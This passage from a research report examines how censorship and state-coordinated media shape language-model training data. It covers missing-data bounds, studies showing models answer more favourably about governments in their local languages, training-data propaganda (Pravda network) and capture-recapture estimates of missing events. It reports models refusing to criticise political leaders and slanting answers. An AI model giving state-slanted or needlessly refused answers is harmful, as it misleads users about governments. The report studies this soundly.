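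A pattern-mixture model instead describes the included and missing documents separately and then combines them. In the newspaper example, the critical share of the target record is the average of 10% and the share the developer assumes for the missing articles. The result is 10% if the missing articles are like the surviving ones, and 50% if 90% of the missing ones are critical. This version is easier to debate because a historian may have an opinion on what kinds of articles disappeared, but probably not on the shape of a survival curve.

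The developer can't confirm either kind of model from the data, so they should run a sensitivity analysis, which means trying a range of assumptions and seeing how much the answer changes. The table shows what the same corpus would imply under different survival probabilities, if the developer knows that 500,000 of the million articles are missing.

| Assumed survival of critical articles | Implied survival of other articles | Critical share of the target record |
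|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 56% | 20% |
| 12.5% | 75% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 9.1% | 100% | 55% |

The top and bottom rows show the lowest and highest possible shares of critical articles. If none of the missing articles were critical, the share is 50,000 in a million, or 5%. If all of them were, it is 550,000 in a million, or 55%. These bounds need no assumption about the censor. They are 50 percentage points apart because half the articles are missing, so a larger corpus with half its articles missing would have bounds just as far apart.

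When data are missing, additional information can narrow the interval of possible values for the quantity being estimated. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) estimated customers' average satisfaction when many had left no rating. They had a language model read each customer's conversation with the service staff and used its assessment as a shadow variable, without assuming that the assessment was accurate. In experiments that combined real conversations with simulated elements, the intervals were about 89% narrower than without the model's assessments.

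The method worked because the conversations remained even when the ratings were missing. For censored news, the equivalent might be the headlines of deleted articles, or readers' comments on them. But if the censor deletes articles because of their headlines, the headline directly affects whether an article survives and is no longer a valid shadow variable.

### How well the theory fits language models

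All of these methods were designed for tables in which each missing value leaves an empty cell, but a document deleted from a corpus usually leaves no such record. Without knowing how many documents are missing, a developer can't calculate f, and the bounds on the critical share widen to nearly the full range from 0% to 100%. Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of missing documents by capture-recapture, which compares overlapping lists.

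The theory fits a developer's own filters much better. The raw crawl contains every document the filter rejected, so the developer can directly measure documents' probabilities of surviving the filter. The theory also fits documents that have lost only a detail, since the rest of the text shows that the detail is missing. The 286 Justice Department pages that Lawfare lists as unrecovered are an intermediate case, because their addresses survive without the text.

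A language model does more than estimate an average, but the same losses affect it. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) states that prediction models in general are affected by whatever process determined which data were observed.

Suppose 100 reports give the death toll of a mining accident. Eighty give 300, and twenty give the official figure of 30. If a censor removes all but four of the eighty, a model that has learned the frequencies in its corpus will answer 300 about one time in six instead of four times in five. Adding more copies of the official report would make the model answer 300 even less often.

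Even with an effective sample size of 1.6, the 500,000 newspaper articles could still teach a model grammar, geography and football results. The 50,000 surviving critical articles might also contain most of the important accusations. But even a correct average can hide a gap. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a sample covering 99% of a population gives almost no error even if it is somewhat biased. That is true of an average, but the missing 1% could include every report of a particular massacre.

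Whether a model can learn about an event depends largely on whether any good account of it survives. If ten critical articles describe an event and each has an independent 10% chance of surviving, there is a 35% chance that all ten disappear. With 50 articles, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Random losses therefore mostly hide events that few people wrote about. But the articles' chances are not independent when a censor searches for the event's name and deletes every match, so 50 articles may be no safer than ten.

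## What a model learns from a controlled press

A government that controls the press changes the available text by removing criticism and circulating approved news. Researchers began looking for the effects in language software before chatbots were common, starting with two Chinese encyclopedias.

### Baidu Baike and Wikipedia

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Developers used to download ready-made embeddings and build other programs on them. Yang and Roberts compared embeddings made with the same method from the censored Baidu Baike and from Chinese Wikipedia.

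They scored each word by subtracting its average similarity to a list of negative words from its average similarity to a list of positive ones. One pair of lists followed the themes of Communist Party propaganda, with synonyms of "stability" and "prosperity" against synonyms of "chaos" and "decline". The other pair came from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. The table shows how far Baidu Baike's scores were above or below Wikipedia's, in standard deviations, for six of the ten groups of words they tested. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

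| Group of words | Propaganda themes | General approval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences are what one would expect from censorship and propaganda. The exception is in the last row, where Baidu Baike's embeddings placed dissidents closer to approving words than Wikipedia's did on the general measure. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike probably had too little text about these people for the software to learn any firm association. Wikipedia was a sixteenth of Baidu Baike's size but had more pages linking to two-thirds of the 18 dissidents. Removing text about a person may therefore leave a model with weak associations for that person rather than hostile ones.

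The embeddings also affected how programs classified news headlines. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label headlines as positive or negative, using the same 5,000 labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. For the best type of program, overall accuracy was similar, at 82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia, but the programs made different mistakes, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed. For example, one headline said Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. A program using Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled it negative, while human readers and the Wikipedia version labelled it positive.

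Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not isolate censorship from the other differences between the encyclopedias. The encyclopedias' editors live in different places and may hold different views, and censorship itself affects who becomes an editor.

### State news in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the question for modern models in six linked studies. They first measured how much state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected for circulation, is in a training corpus. They compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader,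 Xi Jinping.

A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two assistants checked a sample, and even among the weakest matches they judged 86% and 95% of the pairs to involve copying. In all, 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents with keywords for political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

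Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded every such site would still collect most of this text. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Many of the matching pages repeat only a passage or a stock phrase, which makes them harder to filter out than full reprints.

Waight and colleagues also report that matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference, because they counted state text wherever it was copied but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

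OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs that their models had been trained on such text. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase, asked it to continue, and counted the phrase as memorised if the reply was close to the real ending. Five models had memorised between 3% and nearly 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as high as their share for the ordinary phrases.

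The state phrases were formulaic but less predictable than ordinary ones. The researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX, and only about 6% of the state openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings. Models are therefore unlikely to have completed the state phrases by guessing, although they could have learned a phrase from a foreign newspaper that quoted it.

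The researchers have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project site, reports higher rates for newer and larger models. The size of the increase is uncertain because the test also changed. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The new scoring rule accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to contain one.

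### Training a model on scripted news

Finding state text in a corpus does not show that it changes a model's answers. For the third study, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
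- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers trained each version of the model on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained all the copies to answer questions, using the same set of mostly English examples, and asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared every answer with one from the original model, which had received only the question-answering training, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

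After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents made the answers more favourable too, but less so. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it was. The model trained on the other state-controlled news described a "hybrid" system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

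The comparison between the two sets of newspaper articles is the most useful part of the experiment. Both sets covered similar topics in the same years and the same language, so the extra effect probably came from the scripting. But the topics were matched fairly coarsely. Two articles on local politics would count as the same topic even if one was about a corruption case and the other about a new bridge.

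The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same amount of text would have in ordinary training, because the model had little other Chinese text to learn from and was trained on the new articles last, when text tends to have more influence. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism rather than an estimate of the effect in commercial models. They found the same pattern with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training can partly hide what a model learned from scripted news.

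The retrained model's answers also changed in other languages. The change was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training articles. It was smaller in Korean.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state media affect commercial models, a model's answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, since it draws more on Chinese text when answering in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing the original language of either. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions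 about other countries.

The researchers then used language models as judges to compare more answers. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer about China as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The more capable models did not give more consistent answers across languages. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

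The questions in these tests, such as whether a leader is a dictator, are blunter than those most people ask, so the fifth study used 952 real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The study found the same difference. In a sample of the Chinese political requests in that collection, about half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a document for work. Someone who hands in such an essay passes on the slant to readers who may not know that a model wrote it.

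*Model Audit*, another page on the project site, covers nine models that were recent when the paper came out in May 2026. All of them still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The smallest difference it highlights is for a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answer was the more favourable in only 59% of comparisons because its English answers already praised China's political system. A small difference between languages can therefore mean that a model is slanted in both. To get around this, *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers with one another.

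Refusals make the newer results harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused to answer more than a fifth of the questions in at least one language, and the researchers dropped those questions. In the original study, they had kept refusals, which usually lost when compared with a real answer. Dropping them seems fairer, but the refused questions are presumably the most sensitive ones. If so, the results are missing not at random, and the remaining comparisons may not be typical.

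### Thirty-seven countries

China is only one country, and Chinese differs from English in many ways besides press control. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its main language, so one government's press policy can affect much of the text available in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

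For countries with less press freedom, the answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to those in power than the answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two sets of answers were similar or the local ones were more critical. The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish, and for three of the four models when they replaced it with Chinese.

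Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two lowest bands, so the results for heavily controlled media rest on a few cases, including Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Vietnam. But *Cross-National Audit* reports that the pattern also appears in newer models. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, shows it for GPT-5.5, which refused only 2.5% of the questions.

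### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues concede that each of their studies, on its own, has other, possibly more benign explanations. People may write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, even without government pressure. Such national pride could explain the difference between Chinese and English answers, and ordinary Chinese web pages did make Llama's answers somewhat more favourable. It explains the results from the 37 countries less well. If pride were the main cause, Norwegian answers about Norway should also be more favourable than English ones, unless people in countries with a controlled press happen to be prouder.

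A model might also write blander and more positive answers in a language it knows poorly, and several countries with little press freedom have languages that are rare online. To test this, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each local language. If poor language skills were the cause, those answers should have become more favourable too. In general, their favourability did not follow press freedom in the same way, although answers in languages from less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

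The judges could have been biased as well, since GPT-4o assessed answers from GPT models and Claude Opus assessed answers from Claude models. But the nine human assistants found the same difference between Chinese and English, and correcting the judges' assessments with a sample of human labels barely changed the results. The reruns on newer models mostly used a panel of six judges from different companies.

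Post-training is harder to rule out. A model may have learned to adjust its answers to the user's likely country, and the language of a question is a strong clue. Developers may also train models to be careful about certain leaders. Evidence for this comes from a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body set up by Meta. The board asked ten models for material criticising political leaders, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned laws against doing so.

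Two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests. Google presumably trained its two Gemini models on similar web text, so the difference between them probably comes more from post-training than from the Thai press. The board measured refusals rather than favourable answers, so its results do not contradict those of Waight and colleagues. They show that a model can protect a government's reputation for reasons other than state media in its training data.

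Together, the six studies provide good evidence that controlled media influence commercial models. They don't show how much of the difference between languages comes from state media, because nobody outside the companies can retrain those models without it.

### Added text and removed text

The training experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about gaps, because it added approved articles to a model and removed nothing. It therefore measures how approved text crowds out other text more directly than it measures the effect of missing text. In Good Authority, the researchers explain the pattern across countries partly by training data that contains less criticism of the government, but their experiment did not test the effect of missing criticism.

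Adding official text and deleting critical text can produce the same balance, but deletion can also remove facts. Suppose a corpus has 90 critical articles about a government and 90 official ones. The government could reduce the critical share to 10% by publishing another 720 official articles or by deleting 80 of the critical ones. A model might sound equally favourable in both cases. But if the government only added articles, all 90 critical ones would still be in the corpus, with the names and dates they report. After the deletions, only ten would remain, so a fact that appeared in just a few of the originals would probably be lost.

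The CulturaX figures can't separate the effects of state publishing and censorship either. State-coordinated text could account for up to 24% of the documents on a political subject because the government published so much, because censors removed so much else, or both. The comparison between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia has the same limitation.

An experiment to separate the effects would train the same model from scratch on four versions of a corpus.

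| Version | Critical articles | Official articles | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Official text added | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Critical text removed | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Both | 10 | 810 | 1% |

A real test would need far more articles in the same proportions. The researchers would add text on unrelated subjects to make all four versions the same length, and would repeat the training several times to allow for chance. They would also need to start with a subject that journalists had covered freely, because they can't put back criticism that nobody published. They would then ask each model for its opinion of the government and for facts that only the critical articles had reported. If the balance of the text determines a model's opinions, the models trained on the two versions with a 10% share should give similar opinions. If a model's knowledge of facts depends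 on whether any account of them survives, the model trained on the version with critical text removed should do worse on the factual questions.

No experiment of this kind seems to have been published on political text. Waight and colleagues say that training many large models from scratch on different mixtures would be too expensive, although smaller models would cost much less. In the nearest equivalent, O'Brien and colleagues found that adding false documents suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology no better than filtering alone. But their filtered models were already guessing and could hardly do worse, so the result does not show what false or official text would do while the true accounts were still in the corpus.

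## Finding gaps in a corpus and estimating their size

A developer who has the corpus can search it for gaps directly instead of inferring them from a model's answers. But a search finds only what the developer thinks to look for, so the developer first needs a list, made independently of the corpus, of events it ought to cover.

### Choosing the events

The list should come from sources that the suspected censor doesn't control. For protests in a country with a censored press, these might be foreign newspapers, human rights groups and organisations of exiles. These sources have gaps too. Foreign correspondents work mostly in large cities, so a list based on their reports will include few village protests, and the developer won't notice if the corpus lacks them too. It helps to record which sources reported each event, because the developer can later use the overlaps to estimate how many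 events none of them reported.

Each entry needs a date, a place and the names people use for the event in every relevant language. People writing under censorship often avoid the usual name. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th" to mean 4 June, the date of the 1989 killings in Beijing. A search for "June 4th Incident" would miss pages that use only the coded date.

The developer should also list some events for comparison, such as accidents in the same province and year that killed about as many people as the protest did. If the government hid some of the accidents as well, the comparison will make the gap look smaller than it is.

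### Searching the text

Searching trillions of words one after another would take too long. Infini-gram, a search engine from 2024, avoids this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and the last. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), one query takes about 30 milliseconds. *Counting Clues* (2025) used an Infini-gram index of the Dolma corpus that covers 3.4 billion documents and 2.6 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a later version that searches 45.6 terabytes of text and has a public web page for queries.

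These tools count only exact matches, so they miss passages with a different spelling or even a curly quotation mark, and their counts are minimums. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that also finds phrases similar to the query, and tests it on corpora in seven languages, including more than a trillion tokens of English. The tool should help find paraphrases, though a developer still has to supply code words like "May 35th".

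*Counting Clues* reports that Infini-gram's combined searches accept at most four alternatives in one clause and can find two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other. An event with twelve names therefore needs three clauses, and the search may miss a long article that names the town at the beginning and describes the shooting at the end.

A search result of zero needs checking before the developer treats it as a gap. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* points out that an index also returns nothing when it is offline or the query is badly formed. The developer can rule this out by searching for a phrase that the corpus certainly contains.

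A high count also needs checking. Infini-gram counts occurrences, so a page that names an event ten times adds ten to the total. Even a count of documents can mislead, since a hundred pages about a protest may all be copies of one official statement. The developer has to retrieve the documents, group the copies and read a sample to see how many separate accounts exist and whether any include details the official statement leaves out.

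A developer who has the full text of a suppressed report can run a more precise check. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) measures how much of a known song or book appears word for word in a corpus, as the share of the work's words that fall within matching runs of at least some minimum length. The minimum excludes very short runs, which often match by coincidence. If 1,700 words of a 2,000-word report fall within matching runs of 20 words or more, coverage is 85%. If the other 300 words form a single passage, someone may have cut it from the copies that the crawler saved.

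### Comparing the counts

A count means little on its own, because some events attract more attention than others. The invented figures below compare a protest in China with ten accidents that had similar death tolls.

| Documents | Protest | Average accident |
|---|---|---|
| English, in the raw crawl | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Chinese, in the raw crawl | 150 | 9,000 |
| Chinese, after the developer's filters | 6 | 1,350 |

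The accidents have nine Chinese documents for every English one. At that rate the protest would have 10,800 Chinese documents, but the crawl has 150, or 1.4% of that. The English count is a rough measure of how newsworthy the event was.

The estimate of 10,800 may be too high, since foreign newspapers may cover a protest more heavily than an accident. The developer can test how much this matters by calculating the ratio for each accident separately. If the lowest ratio is four Chinese documents for every English one, the estimate for the protest would still be 4,800 Chinese documents, and the crawl would have about 3% of them.

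The last row of the table comes from the developer's filter logs. The filters kept 15% of the Chinese documents about the accidents but only 4% of those about the protest. If the logs record the reason for each rejection, the developer can find the filter responsible, which might be a toxicity classifier that flags the protesters' chants. The developer can restore the 144 rejected documents to the corpus, but thousands more seem to have disappeared before the crawler could collect them.

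To produce such figures, the developer has to label documents by topic before filtering them. Someone who starts from another team's filtered dataset has no logs, but can run the same searches on the raw crawl and compare the results.

Comparing older and newer crawls can show whether pages disappeared after publication. The difficulty is that pages disappear all the time. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, studied 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. They modelled the share of one crawl's pages that reappear in another crawl *t* years later as

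share = c × αᵗ

Here c is the fraction of available pages that each crawl saves, and α is the fraction of pages that survive from one year to the next. The estimates were 0.46 for c and 0.73 for α. Even without censorship, then, only about 34% of the pages in one crawl would reappear a year later, and 25% after two years.

A developer should compare pages about an event, such as a protest, with other pages from the same sites. If 170 of 500 other pages reappear after a year but only 40 of 500 pages about the protest do, ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain the difference. Paris and colleagues compared addresses rather than text, and warn that a page can keep its address while its content changes. To catch an edited article, the developer has to compare the wording of the earlier and later copies.

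### Two searches of Common Crawl

Two published searches of Common Crawl looked for state propaganda rather than missing events, but they faced the same measurement problems. Ahmed and colleagues found 325 of 326 official Chinese sites, checking only whether each site was present. A newspaper that had lost most of its political reporting would pass this test too, so running the test on independent sites would reveal little about gaps.

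*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab, counts pages in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish propaganda in huge quantities. Common Crawl's entire archive had 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by pointing them to a sitemap, a list of its pages.

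DFRLab expects this material to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but the count alone can't support so strong a claim. Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of the archive, and their effect on any subject depends on how much other text covers it, which DFRLab did not count.

DFRLab also looked for sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Common Crawl had indexed many of them, but the several saved pages that DFRLab opened contained no article text. The sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved the pages without the articles.

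This gap is accidental, because the crawler would treat any site built this way the same, including a dissident's. Press releases on the Glassbridge domains loaded without JavaScript, and the crawler saved them normally. A developer who counted only addresses would overestimate how much Glassbridge text the crawl contains.

### From the crawl to the model

A page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model, since developers discard most of what they download. Ahmed and colleagues could only infer that leading chatbots had been trained on the sites the researchers found. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say they train on publicly available data, which Ahmed and colleagues think probably includes Common Crawl.

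DFRLab tested the link with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no post-training. The researchers gave it the opening of a text to complete, as Waight and colleagues had done with other models. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced most of a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that had appeared on a Glassbridge domain.

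The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. DFRLab rightly concludes that presence in the crawl does not guarantee use in training, but the failed test doesn't prove that Meta left the pages out. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama may have trained on these articles once and still be unable to reproduce them. Nor does the successful test prove that the RT article came from Common Crawl, because Meta could have collected it from somewhere else. The Pravda pages could not be tested in this way, since nearly all of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

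If a model's training data is open, people can check it directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text.

### Estimating how many events no list contains

Searching a corpus can show which listed events are missing from it, but some events may not be on any list. Capture-recapture estimates the number of unlisted events. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If 40% are marked, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

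The same reasoning works for lists of events. Suppose a news agency has listed 600 protests and an exile group has listed 500, and 300 are on both lists. The agency has therefore listed 60% of the exile group's protests. If it has also listed 60% of all protests, the total is 1,000. Together, the lists contain 800 different protests, so 200 are on neither.

HRDAG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, derives the general formula. Let N be the unknown total, A and B the sizes of the lists, and M the number of events on both. An event's chance of being on the first list is A/N, and its chance of being on the second is B/N. If the two are independent, its chance of being on both is the product, so

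A/N × B/N = M/N

N = A × B / M = 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The formula also works only if every event has the same chance of getting onto a given list and the developer matches events accurately between lists. If the developer fails to match 50 of the 300 shared protests because the lists spell place names differently, the estimate rises to 1,200.

Censorship makes independence unlikely, and the error can go either way. In this table, the lists always have 600 and 500 protests.

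| Situation | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rival sources rarely hear of the same protests | 200 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Censors hide the same protests from both | 400 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Another 400 protests can't reach either list | 300 | 1,000 | 1,400 |

In the second row, witnesses who trust one source, the exile group or the agency, may refuse to talk to the other. This makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. In the third row, roadblocks and arrests hide some protests from both sources, while news of the others reaches both easily. This is probably the more common problem under censorship, and it makes the estimate too low.

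The last row violates the positivity condition. Soldiers have sealed off a region, and nobody outside hears of the 400 protests there. Both lists would be the same if those protests had never happened, so no calculation on the lists can reveal them.

### Adding a third list

With only two lists, the developer can't test whether they are independent, as Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) explain in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* explains that researchers with three or more lists can model the relationship between them instead of assuming that there is none, even if the first two come from hostile organisations. The following invented counts show how.

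| | On lists 1 and 2 | List 1 only | List 2 only | Neither 1 nor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On list 3 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not on list 3 | 120 | 200 | 120 | ? |

Among the events on the third list, the developer can see even those that the first two missed. Multiplying the outer numbers in that row and dividing by the product of the inner ones gives 60 × 100 / (60 × 40) = 2.5. Independent lists would give 1, so events on one of the first two lists are more likely to be on the other as well. If the same relationship holds in the bottom row, then

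120 × ? / (200 × 120) = 2.5

and the missing number is 500. Added to the 700 listed events, that makes a total of 1,200.

But the developer has to assume that the relationship is the same in both rows. If the figure for the bottom row were 5 instead of 2.5, there would be 1,000 unlisted events, and all seven known counts would stay the same. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) proves that this kind of assumption places no restriction on the observed data, so a good fit to the listed events can't confirm it. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy therefore suggest a sensitivity analysis.

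Later evidence has sometimes supported such estimates. In 2002, Patrick Ball and colleagues estimated that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians had died between March and June 1999, although only about 4,400 deaths had been documented. HRDAG reports that by 2011, a project that spent over a decade collecting names had recorded about 14,000 deaths and disappearances, most of them from those months. The later figure covers two years and includes some soldiers, so the match is only approximate, but the later count shows that the early lists had missed thousands of deaths.

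### The dispute over Peru

Researchers who started from the same lists of deaths in Peru reached estimates that differed by tens of thousands. The Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla group, fought the Peruvian state from 1980 until about 2000. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had about 24,000 records of people who had been killed or disappeared. In 2003 its statisticians estimated that 69,280 people had died, and attributed 46% of the deaths to the Shining Path and 30% to the state.

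Human rights groups had mostly recorded killings by the state, so the lists overlapped very unevenly. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) reports that 9,034 of the 9,336 records of killings by the Shining Path were only on the commission's own list. This was too little overlap to estimate the Shining Path's victims directly, so the statisticians estimated the victims of both sides together and subtracted a separate estimate of the state's victims.

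Rendon (2012), in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties*, argued that this method gave far too high a number because pooling two groups that appear on different lists makes the overlap look small. He compared this to a biologist who often recaptures raccoons but never possums, estimates the two species together, and then subtracts the raccoons to get the number of possums. Rendon estimated deaths only where the lists overlapped enough, and got a total of about 28,000, 60% of them caused by the state.

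Rendon's criticism of the subtraction was reasonable, but his total was too low. Between 2001 and 2006, a separate government project had collected the names of 20,468 victims. When Manrique-Vallier and colleagues merged these with the older lists, they counted 34,962 different people, nearly 7,000 more than Rendon's estimate of all deaths, listed and unlisted. His estimate could be right only if the merged list still contained a very large number of unrecognised duplicates.

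Rendon later raised his total to about 48,000, including 18,341 killings by the Shining Path. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019) replied that the Shining Path figure was still below the number of victims already on record. After a statistical procedure had assigned perpetrators to the records that lacked one, 4,340 of the Shining Path's victims were in both the 2003 data and the newer government list, 6,294 were only in the 2003 data and 9,002 were only in the newer list. That makes 19,636 documented victims, to which the two-list formula would add 13,055 unlisted ones, for a total of 32,691. HRDAG warned against relying on this total because the lists were not independent and some deaths were much more likely to be recorded than others.

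Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, who had all worked on the commission's estimate, used seven lists and a model that sorts victims into groups with different chances of being listed. When they separated victims by perpetrator but not by region, they estimated a total of 80,562. After also dividing the country into 26 regions and assigning the records with no known perpetrator, they recommended an estimate of 58,234, with a 95% interval from 56,741 to 61,289.

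They also published a second estimate, 65,958, with an interval from 61,462 to 75,387. It used the same records and model but a weaker starting assumption about how likely victims were to be listed. The two intervals do not overlap. Each covers only the uncertainty that remains once the assumptions are fixed, so a reader who saw only one would think the total was known much more precisely than it is.

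*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) reanalyzed the commission's data with another method and estimated 68,874 deaths, close to the original figure. The later studies are good evidence that most deaths were missing from the commission's records, but they don't settle whether the total was closer to 58,000 or 69,000.

### Has anyone tried this on training data?

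Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of how many suppressed events are missing from a training corpus. The closest work counts websites. In 1998 Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between six search engines to estimate the size of the web. They noted that the engines tended to index the same pages, so their estimate was a minimum. Paris, Paris and Baumann cite a 2004 reanalysis that put the estimate about two and a half times higher.

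Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, applied a related method to Common Crawl itself and estimated its coverage at about 78% per crawl. They counted domains, so a newspaper counts as covered even if the crawler has saved only one of its articles. They also had to model about 40% of the domains as a permanent core that appears in every crawl, because a model that gave all domains the same chance of appearing did not fit the data.

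Others have used the idea on related problems. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reviews attempts to estimate how many entries are missing from databases such as Wikidata. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies capture-recapture to repeated samples from a language model. It uses the number of items that appeared once or twice to estimate how many have not yet appeared. According to the paper, this estimate covers only items that the same sampling process could still produce.

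A developer trying the method on suppressed events should not use the corpus as one of the lists. If the crawler saved the news agency's website, the corpus will contain nearly every protest on the agency's list, and the large overlap will make the estimate too low. It would be safer to estimate the total from outside lists and then search the corpus separately.

Suppose the outside lists contain 800 protests and suggest a total of about 1,000, and the corpus mentions 400 of the 800. The corpus covers 50% of the total if it mentions unlisted protests at the same rate as listed ones, and 40% if it mentions none of them. The true figure is probably in between, because an unlisted protest is less likely to have left text for a crawler to save. The developer would then know roughly how many protests are missing, but would have no names or dates to use in searching for the 200 unlisted ones.

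## Testing what models know about suppressed events

Most leading developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't search it for missing events and can only question the finished model. In a knowledge audit, an auditor asks a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with facts the auditor has established from other sources.

### Designing the audit

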